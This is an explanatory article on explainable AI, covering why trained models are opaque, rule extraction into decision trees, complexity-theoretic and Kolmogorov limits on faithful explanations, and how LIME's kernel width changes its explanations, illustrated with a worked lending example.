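# Explainable AI: goals, methods and the limits of simplified explanations for opaque machine-learning models

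## What explainable AI is and who asks for explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to give people understandable reasons for what a machine-learning model does. For example, someone may want to know why a bank's model refused a loan or why a hospital's model marked an X-ray as suspicious. For many of the models now in use, nobody can find the answer by inspecting the model itself. Researchers have therefore built separate methods that summarise a model's behaviour in a form short enough to read, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. However, these summaries leave things out, and a reader who cannot follow the model will struggle to notice what is missing.

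### Written programs and trained models

Ordinary software follows instructions that its programmers wrote. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence explainability* how engineers usually set out requirements, turn them into a design, write the code, and test the parts as they put them together. If a hand-written lending program refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, a manager can find the line of code that contains this condition and ask its author for the reason.

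In supervised learning, developers collect examples with known answers, such as past loans marked as repaid or not. They choose a general form for the model, often a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the result on. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the signal passes. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the rest of the procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and a training algorithm, usually a version of gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step from their initial values to reduce the loss. The developers then test the network on examples they held back. If it does well, they put it to use. If not,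 they change the settings and train it again.

No one writes down a rule about debts. Training produces a long list of weights, and whatever rule the network follows is implicit in them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) contrasts this with video games, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a generative AI system summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it produced one word and not another. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

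### Why a model can be opaque

People fail to understand a model for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One is secrecy. A lender may know how its score works but decline to publish it, in which case disclosure would solve the problem. Another is lack of training, which the researcher Jenna Burrell called "technical illiteracy". An applicant may have the code but be unable to read it, though an engineer could.

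Neither remedy solves the problem of complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. And since training produced part of the program, perhaps nobody knows which elements come from the designers' decisions and which from the data. Inspecting the model might not help much either. McDermid and colleagues note that a model's structure may not match the features a person would use, and that some image classifiers change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for a human to see. Stein and Raidl add that the training process is also hard to understand, even for designers with full access to every step.

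XAI is mostly a response to this last kind of opacity. It can overlap with secrecy, however, because an organisation chooses how complex a model to use. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that they can often make useful disclosures even about a model nobody can explain. A lender that says its model is too complex to explain may have chosen that complexity, and a regulator can reasonably ask why.

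### A lending example and the basic terms

The vocabulary of the field is easier to pin down on a small invented case. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no facts: steady income (x1), low debt (x2) and a clean repayment record (x3), each counting as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

f = 20 + 20·x1 + 10·x3 + 40·x1·x2

and the lender approves at 55 or more. The last term needs a second look. Its 40 points go only to applicants who have both a steady income and low debt, so low debt without a steady income earns nothing. Three yes-or-no facts allow eight kinds of applicant.

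| Steady income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Clean record (x3) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 (applicant B) | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 (applicant A) | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | approve |

Applicant A has a steady income and a clean record but too much debt, and scores 50. Applicant B has only the clean record and scores 30. The lender refuses both. This formula stands in for a model that has millions or billions of weights instead of four numbers and that nobody can read. Because the formula is readable, anyone can check an explanation against what it computes.

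Now suppose that A and the lender's own staff see only the three facts and the score. To them the formula is a *black-box model*, because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow how it gets from one to the other. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, stress that opacity depends on who is looking, so a model that its developers understand may be opaque to everyone else. When the same formula is written out, it is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to read and follow directly.

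Someone who wants to understand a black box needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as A's score of 50, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A correct global explanation here is that the lender approves applicants who have both a steady income and low debt, and nobody else. The repayment record changes the score by 10 points but never changes a decision.

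A *feature attribution* lists how much each input contributed to an output. For A, steady income contributed 20 points, the clean record 10 and debt 0, on top of the 20 points everyone gets. The list is harder to write for an applicant with all three advantages, because 40 of the points come from steady income and low debt together, and the method has to divide them. A *counterfactual explanation* states which change to the input would have changed the output. With low debt, A would have scored 90 and got the loan. B would have needed both a steady income and low debt, since either one alone leaves the score at 50 or below.

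A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or near one case. Suppose an analyst wants a surrogate that gives each fact a fixed number of points, and picks the one with the smallest squared error across the eight kinds of applicant. The result is 10 + 40·x1 + 20·x2 + 10·x3. It matches the lender's decision for seven of the eight kinds, but it misses every true score by 10 points. It gives A a 60, which would mean approval, although the lender refused A. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and this surrogate is unfaithful for A, who might ask to see it.

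Afroogh and colleagues conclude that a post-hoc explanation of a real black box must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if a simple model were known to match the original completely, the original would never have been a black box. This conclusion is partly true by definition. An explanation can also describe one thing exactly while omitting another, as the two-condition rule above does by reproducing all of the lender's decisions but not the scores.

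Another approach, *mechanistic interpretability*, is to study a neural network's internal parts and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Amodei gives the example of an image network in which a neuron that responds to cars takes input from neurons that respond to wheels.

The remaining terms describe the person who receives the system's output, such as a loan officer who treats the score as advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong, as when the officer turns away a sound borrower because the score was low. Trust is a feeling of confidence, and it differs from reliance because an officer may distrust the score and still follow it. Usage in the field is loose, and some writers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms.

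### From expert systems to language models

People have wanted explanations from computers since about the time of the first programs that gave expert advice. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections by applying rules that its builders had taken from specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how it explained its reasoning. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was applying, in English. Under this rule, if the organism had a certain staining, shape and use of oxygen, an infection from outside the hospital was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served, and HOW showed the grounds for an earlier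 conclusion. The physician read a translation of the rule the program actually used, so there was little doubt that the explanation was faithful. However, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, report that MYCIN held little of the medical knowledge that would tell a student why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions.

The name "Explainable AI (XAI)" came later, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). It referred to a feature of a US Army training game that let a player click on a computer-controlled soldier after a mission and ask about its platoon's behaviour. That game also ran on tasks and rules that people had written, but by the 2010s the most successful systems did not. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe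 models, including deep neural networks, that perform well but are opaque. The Pentagon research programme they report on helped make post-hoc explanation a mainstream pursuit. The problem is much larger in scale for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and the techniques for explaining a model's internal workings rest on major simplifying assumptions.

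### What people want from an explanation

People who ask for explanations rarely want the same thing. McDermid and colleagues list people affected by a prediction, such as mortgage applicants and hospital patients, as well as clinicians, regulators, accident investigators, courts and insurers. Researchers also disagree about what an explainable model should achieve. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) found almost no full agreement on this among the papers it reviewed.

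Scientists want to learn about the world, but as Amodei observes, a model may predict DNA or protein sequence data well without giving biologists any insight into the biology. An explanation of the model is at best a step towards that insight, because it describes how the model works, and the model may have learned a pattern that reflects how the data were collected more than the organism.

Businesses have to answer to customers and supervisors, and want to find faults before those people do. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which discusses financial institutions, calls explainability essential for transparency, accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust. The law may require an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments. An applicant such as A has a narrower interest in whether the refusal was a mistake and what would reverse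 it.

Armed forces want to know when to depend on a system and when to overrule it. Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst who must decide which recommendations to report from software that often raises false alarms. The analyst needs a local explanation, which covers a single output. Gunning and Aha also describe an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs a good idea of how it will behave on the next mission. An explanation of one past decision may not help the operator much, because the operator has to predict behavior in situations that have not yet come up.

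All of these hopes depend on a chain of cause and effect. In Gunning and Aha's version, an explanation improves the user's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, which then helps the user perform the task and trust the system to the right degree. Similarly, Buchanan and Shortliffe assumed in 1984 that users who understand how a program reached its conclusions in several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be readier to trust it on new ones. Physicians, who bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do, need to understand a recommendation before they act on it. Buchanan and Shortliffe could point to a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey recorded what physicians wanted and doesn't show whether explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

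Each of these steps can fail. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) call the path from explainability to goals such as trust "far from obvious" in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, and McDermid and colleagues warn that an explanation that looks more rigorous and complete than it is will produce unwarranted trust in the system. They also doubt that describing a model is enough to provide accountability. An XAI method may show that an input carried a large weight, but the people who chose the data and trained the model have to justify that weight. Even with a perfectly faithful account of the score of 50, A would still have good reason to ask the lender why low debt should add 40 points with a steady income and none without one.

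## Why a complex model's knowledge usually cannot be written out in full

The lender's formula and the rule that reproduces its decisions each fit on one line. For some thirty years, researchers have attempted *rule extraction*, which means trying to produce a page of rules that gives the same answers as a trained neural network. The results are usually either short and approximate or exact and far too long to read. A better way of writing the rules would sometimes help, but in other cases there may be no short version.

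### Growing a tree from a network's answers

A *decision tree* is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict, called a leaf. In a tree for the lender, the first question is whether the applicant has a steady income. A "no" leads to refusal, and a "yes" leads to a question about debt, whose answer determines the verdict. To explain one decision, a reader follows a single path from the first question to a leaf.

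The usual algorithms grow such trees from training examples. Each question divides the examples among its branches, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few of them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduces TREPAN, an algorithm that avoids this problem by treating a trained network as a black box and using it to classify as many new examples as the tree needs.

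TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true labels with the network's answers, because the tree is supposed to imitate the network, mistakes included. At this point the tree is a single leaf. The algorithm then repeatedly picks the leaf where another question could do the most good, using the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − faithfulness(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that end up at leaf n, and faithfulness(n) is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf that receives 30% of cases with 90% agreement scores 0.03, so it takes priority over one that receives 5% of cases with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

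To choose a question for that leaf, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 examples that would reach it. If the training data contain too few, it generates more by drawing each feature's value at random, according to how common the values are in the training data, and using only values that fit the earlier answers on the path. The network classifies these generated examples. TREPAN then looks for the single test that best separates the network's answers and tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, which an example passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold. For the lender, the single question "at least 2 of: steady income, low debt" captures every decision.

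A leaf is not split further once the network almost certainly gives the same answer to nearly all the inputs that reach it. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions. They included the limit because in some fields a tree would have to be very large to match the network closely.

They tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying starts), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. For comparison, they grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

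| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Agreement of TREPAN tree with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees were small, averaging 9 to 12 questions. On the protein problem TREPAN used 10 questions and C4.5 used 155, although TREPAN's questions were longer. TREPAN's trees were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. For anyone who wants an explanation, however, agreement with the network matters more than accuracy. On the promoter problem the tree and the network gave different answers in one test case out of seven, and in those cases the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. Craven and Shavlik measured how easy the trees were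 to understand by counting questions and symbols, without asking anyone to read them.

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried a more flexible kind of tree on images. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. In a *soft* decision tree, each question applies a filter, a grid of weights laid over the image. The weighted sum of the pixels determines the probability of going right instead of left, and each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. They trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the neural network's predicted probabilities, which carry more information than a label alone.

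On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. A decision tree eight questions deep reached 94.45% when it learned from the labels alone and 96.76% when it was distilled with the network's help. Distillation closed about half the gap, but the distilled tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. The two can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so these figures imply that they differed on roughly 2.5% to 4% of the images. The loss was greater on a set of printed letters described by numerical measurements, where a group of networks scored 95.9% and the distilled tree 81.0%, so they must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the letters.

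Frosst and Hinton took their tree's answer from the single most probable leaf, although averaging over all the leaves would have been slightly more accurate. They did this so that an explanation would need only the filters on one path, instead of every filter in the tree. Even one path takes a fair amount of effort to understand. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a path of eight filters contains over 6,000 weights, which people can view as pictures but not read as rules. Some of these pictures make sense. One filter low in a smaller tree separated 3s from 8s by whether there was ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed.

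### One function in several languages

Some of this loss comes from the tree format. Suppose a model takes 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1 (the *parity* function). A tree that tests one input per question has to test all 20 on every path, because flipping any untested input changes the answer. The tree therefore needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. At 50 leaves to a page, it would fill about 21,000 pages.

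A neural network can do the same job with 20 hidden units, the neurons between the inputs and the output. Each unit adds up all the inputs. The first unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on up to 20. The output neuron then adds these signals with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If three inputs are 1, the first three units respond and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four inputs are 1, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The network uses 440 numbers: 400 weights from inputs to hidden units, 20 thresholds and 20 output weights. The same function can be written in one English sentence, "Answer 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1."

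A tree for parity can also be small if it can use tests of the form "are at least m of the 20 inputs 1?" It then needs 21 leaves, and no case takes more than five tests. TREPAN allows tests of this form but would be unlikely to find this tree, because its search starts from the best single-input test, and in parity every input is useless by itself. TREPAN also forbids most repeated uses of a feature along one path, because otherwise generating examples that fit the path could become a hard logic problem.

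So the length an explanation needs depends on the language it is written in. The English sentence is short because its readers already know what "odd" means. If a network has learned a pattern in X-rays that radiologists have no word for, anyone explaining the network must first define that pattern, however long the definition has to be.

Parity is also an extreme case of how badly an approximation can fail, because a tree that tests 19 of the 20 inputs is right exactly half the time, no better than random guessing. Approximation worked much better on Craven and Shavlik's problems, where a few questions captured most of what their networks did. How much a reader can learn from a short tree therefore depends on the task, and people can usually find out only by trying.

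### The cost of finding and checking an explanation

Even where a short rule exists, finding it may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a method can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For *NP-hard* problems, every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists. The standard early reference for neural networks is a technical report, Golea (1996), *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. It is usually credited with showing that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, and that learning the rules directly from data is no easier.

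Checking a rule already found can be just as hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". A single counterexample refutes such a rule, but confirming it requires ruling out every possible counterexample. Wurm proves that this problem is *co-NP-complete*, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical puzzle about yes-or-no variables has no solution. The proof turns any such puzzle into a small network that outputs 1 when given a solution and always stays below 1 if none exists. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast rule-checker could settle every such puzzle.

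With the lender's three facts, anyone can check a rule by reading eight rows. With 20 facts, a computer can still check all of the roughly one million rows, but 100 facts produce about 10^30, too many for a computer to check. Some methods can often avoid going through every row, but they aren't guaranteed to do so for every network.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this kind of result to compare types of model. They asked how hard it is to answer particular questions about a model whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. One question is what smallest change would flip the output, and the answer is a counterfactual explanation. Applicant A would need only one change, from high debt to low. Another is what the smallest *sufficient reason* is, meaning a set of facts that fixes the output whatever the other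 facts are. A's high debt is a sufficient reason because the lender refuses everybody with high debt. A third is how many of the remaining possibilities get a yes once some facts are fixed. For example, the lender approves two of the four kinds of applicant with a steady income.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
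| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial time | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many remaining cases get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The tree-like diagrams include ordinary decision trees, and the linear models add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in the class NP, and #P-complete problems are the corresponding counting problems, which researchers believe are even harder.

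On three of the four questions, networks are harder than both simpler types, which fits the common view that they are harder to interpret. The ranking of the simpler types depends on the question. A person can follow any path through a tree, yet finding the shortest sufficient reason in a tree-like diagram may take an impractically long search. Linear models are as hard as networks for counting. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability. Computing time does not measure whether a person would understand the answer.

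These results concern exact answers in the worst case. The network someone wants to explain may be much easier to analyze than the worst one of its size, and an approximate answer sometimes takes little computation. An analyst who wants to know what share of cases a model approves can try 10,000 random ones and will usually be within one percentage point, even if the exact share is infeasible to compute. But sampling cannot confirm that a rule holds without exception, because a case the analyst did not try may break it.

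### A limit for explanations of any form

A limit on decision-tree explanations does not automatically apply to explanations in English or program code. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan et al., 2024), for example, studies the trade-off between a decision tree's height and how well it approximates a model. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) points out that tree explanations cannot necessarily be shortened with reusable subroutines, and proves a limit that applies to explanations in any form. This limit, which the paper calls a quadrilemma, is that no AI system can combine a complex task, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness.

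The proof requires precise definitions of these four things. Suzuki and Wang measure the task's complexity with *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of an output y given an input x, written C(y|x), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces y from x. A text that repeats "01" a million times has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Two million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will produce them.

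The measure of performance here is *perplexity*, which is 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the AI assigns to the correct output y. If a language model assigns a probability of 1/8 to the correct continuation of a text, its perplexity is 8 and its log perplexity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An AI that was certain of the correct output would have a log perplexity of 0 bits.

An explanation e_x of the AI's behaviour on input x is *completely faithful*, in their definition, if a program fixed in advance can compute from it the probability of every possible output, to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with something it requires, which is that the explanation be short. Their inequality, with all quantities in bits, is

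E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e_X| + 2·log(L·|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

E stands for the average over the inputs and correct outputs of the task, |e_X| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits a character takes (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI. The AI's average log perplexity plus the average length of its explanations must be at least as large as the average complexity of the correct outputs, apart from a constant and a logarithmic term that matters little for long explanations. If the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's log perplexity is 2,000 bits, the explanations must make up the remaining 8,000 bits, which is a little over 1,100 characters on average, leaving the constant aside.

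The proof is an argument about data compression. Imagine a line from 0 to 1, divided so that each possible output gets a stretch as long as the probability the AI gives it. Anyone who knows these probabilities can identify an output by giving a point in its stretch. A likely output has a long stretch, so a few digits are enough, and an unlikely one needs many. The number of digits is about the log perplexity. Now a completely faithful explanation supplies all the probabilities. The explanation, the digits and a fixed decoding program therefore add up to a program that produces the correct output, and by definition no program for that output can be shorter than its Kolmogorov complexity. (The logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin.)

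### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations. It does not cover an explanation that gets every probability right to within one percentage point, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work. They conclude that people should stop looking for complete explanations of large AI systems and explain only the parts that matter for an application. They acknowledge that the inequality also allows the option of using a weaker AI that has a short and complete explanation.

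An explanation has to be long when the correct outputs are complex and the AI can nevertheless predict them. An AI that reliably answers a million unrelated factual questions has to contain the answers in some form, and so does any completely faithful description of it. Complexity that comes from randomness does not require a long explanation, because randomness raises the log perplexity too. A sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has a complexity of around 1,000 bits, but even a perfect forecaster has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits, since nobody can do better than even odds on each flip. The explanation has no gap to fill between the two, so "each flip is fair" is enough.

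The inequality is a weak constraint for a single short answer. A program can always just print the answer, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. A lender's yes or no has a complexity of a few bits at most, which is negligible next to the constant. The theorem therefore does not rule out giving A a short and completely faithful explanation. The constraint becomes strong for global explanations. If someone treats a million questions as one long input, a single explanation of the model has to account for a million answers, and the complexity they do not share adds up.

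The choice of language still matters, because the constant c depends on the program that interprets explanations. If that program already contained a copy of the model, the explanation could be a single word. Suzuki and Wang avoid this by fixing the interpreting program before anyone chooses the AI. That condition is reasonable for human readers, who do not already know the model. But readers can learn new concepts, and a field that found the right ones could write shorter explanations than it can today.

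Suzuki and Wang note that a model's program code and weights are already a complete explanation of its behaviour. But a model with 7 billion weights, small by present standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. They estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years. A 1,000-page textbook, which students can read, holds perhaps 17 million bits, or about 3,000 times fewer. Nobody knows where in that range, or outside it, the shortest complete explanation of a real model would fall. The average complexity in the inequality is practically impossible to calculate. Suzuki and Wang base their hypothesis that it is large on the observation that programs did not write good text until models became very big.

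Length is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. Suzuki and Wang argue that the theorem covers even long explanations that may be readable because they are repetitive, since a repetitive text has a short equivalent. A short explanation can also be impossible to follow. This doesn't weaken an impossibility proof, but it does mean that a reader might learn nothing from even a short, completely faithful program.

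### Whether a perfect explanation would be the model itself

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a simpler argument for the same conclusion in 2019. She argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. She used this to argue for models that people can read from the start. Afroogh and colleagues doubt explanations of black boxes for much the same reason.

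The difficulty with the argument is the word "equal", because two different descriptions can give the same output for every input. The English sentence for parity and the network of 440 numbers agree on all 1,048,576 inputs, but a person can read the sentence and would struggle to read the network. The network is a black box until somebody finds the sentence, which then explains it perfectly. Whether people still call it a black box after that is a question of naming. So the argument does not show that a long model has no short equivalent.

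Rudin's practical point still holds despite this objection. Someone who has a short rule and knows that it matches the network on every input may as well use the rule. But they first have to find the rule, perhaps by training a network, and they have to know that it matches. Someone who can see the parity network's weights can prove this in a few lines, by noting that the units count the inputs and the alternating signs cancel in pairs. Someone who can only query the network would have to try every input, because a network that differed from parity on just one input would look the same until that input was tried.

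Access to a model's internals can therefore change what is practical to compute. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns networks into decision trees in polynomial time, faster than the best methods for learning such trees from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that a weighted sum of the network's internal signals can recover each intermediate step of the computation. Whether this holds for a given network has to be tested empirically, and the same question arises in research on models' internal circuits.

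No such advance would shorten the parity tree with single-input questions. That format requires 1,048,576 leaves, so only a change of format helps. An exact rule for a large network, by contrast, may be out of reach today only because the search takes too much computation, and a better algorithm or a useful regularity in the weights could bring it within reach. In practice it is hard to tell these situations apart. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out the length of the shortest description for every case, so a long and fruitless search for a short explanation does not prove that there is none.

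## Explaining one decision by probing the model around it

A complete description of a complex model may be far too long to read, but applicant A only wants to know about one score. Anyone who can send inputs to the lender's model and see the scores can change A's facts and see how the score changes. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, turns the results into a point value for each fact. Other methods turn them into a rule, or into a single change that would have reversed the decision.

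### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). Its premise is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave almost like a simple points system close to one case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME deletes random words. For a photograph, it greys out random patches. For applicant A, it would flip some of the three facts.
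2. Run every copy through the black box and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which gives each feature a fixed number of points, so that it matches the outputs as well as possible, with the closest copies counting most.

The weight of a copy z of the original input x is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the *kernel width*. With a small width, only the nearest copies count for much. The explanation is then the simple model g that minimises

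L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, and z′ is a yes-or-no description of the copy z, such as which words are still present. LIME needs this second description because the black box may work on unreadable numbers. L is the weighted sum of the simple model's squared errors, so it measures how unfaithful the simple model is to f near x. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any simple model that used more than K features, and in several of their tests K was 10.

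"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. These classifiers were deliberately simple enough to read, and each output depended on at most 10 features. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is encouraging, but such models are much easier to explain than the ones that need LIME.

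A more useful result came from a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-back posts had the same headers, so the accuracy test could not expose the problem. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 69.0% for a version trained without many of the misleading words.

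Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one.

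### How the choice of neighbourhood changes the explanation

The lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so an analyst can query all of them instead of sampling at random. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each kind. If all eight count equally, the best fit is the earlier surrogate, 10 + 40·x1 + 20·x2 + 10·x3, which ranks income above debt and wrongly approves A with a score of 60.

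Now suppose that each flipped fact cuts the weight to a quarter, so that an applicant who differs from A in one fact counts 1/4 as much as A, and one who differs in two facts counts 1/16. The best fit becomes

13.6 + 28·x1 + 32·x2 + 10·x3

Debt now ranks first, and the predicted score for A is 51.6, which means a refusal. Both calculations are correct. Low debt earns points only if the applicant also has a steady income. A does, so among applicants close to A, low debt is worth nearly the full 40 points. Giving more weight to applicants without a steady income lowers its average value towards 20.

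| Weight left after each flipped fact | Points for steady income | Points for low debt | Points for clean record | Predicted score for A (true score 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 60, approve |
| 55% | 34.2 | 25.8 | 10 | 55.1, approve |
| 25% | 28 | 32 | 10 | 51.6, refuse |
| close to 0% | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50, refuse |

The 55% row corresponds to LIME's usual setting. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default kernel width as ¾ of the square root of the number of features. With three facts and D² equal to the number of flipped facts, each flip reduces the weight to about 55% of its previous value. A loan officer who kept the default would give A an explanation of an approval.

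A narrow neighbourhood can also make the fit inaccurate for some applicants. The fit with quarter weights predicts 55.6 for someone with low debt and a clean record but no steady income, but the lender gives that person 30. A reader can't tell from the list of points that it shouldn't be applied there.

Trained models show the same sensitivity. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on measurements of wines. Raising the kernel width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and lowering it to 0.1 set every coefficient to zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can even change sign with the width, so a feature seems to count for an output at one setting and against it at another. The paper suggests using large widths, where the coefficients stabilize. But they stabilize because a very large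 width in effect gives every copy the same weight, which means the explanation is no longer local. For A, this produces the 60.

Random sampling also makes the explanation vary, because a second run on the same case uses different altered copies. More samples reduce this variation, and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that with enough of them LIME's coefficients settle close to values that one can calculate in advance. But those values depend on the width, and in one of the paper's experiments LIME gave two inputs clearly different coefficients even though the model was equally sensitive to both.

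*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a problem with LIME that neither more samples nor exact calculation would fix. If a model uses one pair of inputs when a switch is off and another pair when it is on, LIME can give credit to the pair not in use. So can Shapley values, another way of dividing an output among inputs. Applicant B, who has only the clean record, is an example. A fit around B with quarter weights is 18.4 + 28·x1 + 8·x2 + 10·x3. It gives low debt 8 points, although lowering B's debt alone would leave the score at 30.

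Recent measurements suggest that this matters more for some tasks than others. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports that LIME's explanations of a model that detects faults in energy systems were very consistent across repeated runs. Its explanations of a neural network that predicts energy use varied more for cases near the boundary between building types. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested a LIME variant with a curved surrogate and tighter sampling on diabetes and wine data, and found that it followed the black box more closely than LIME did and that its error varied less.

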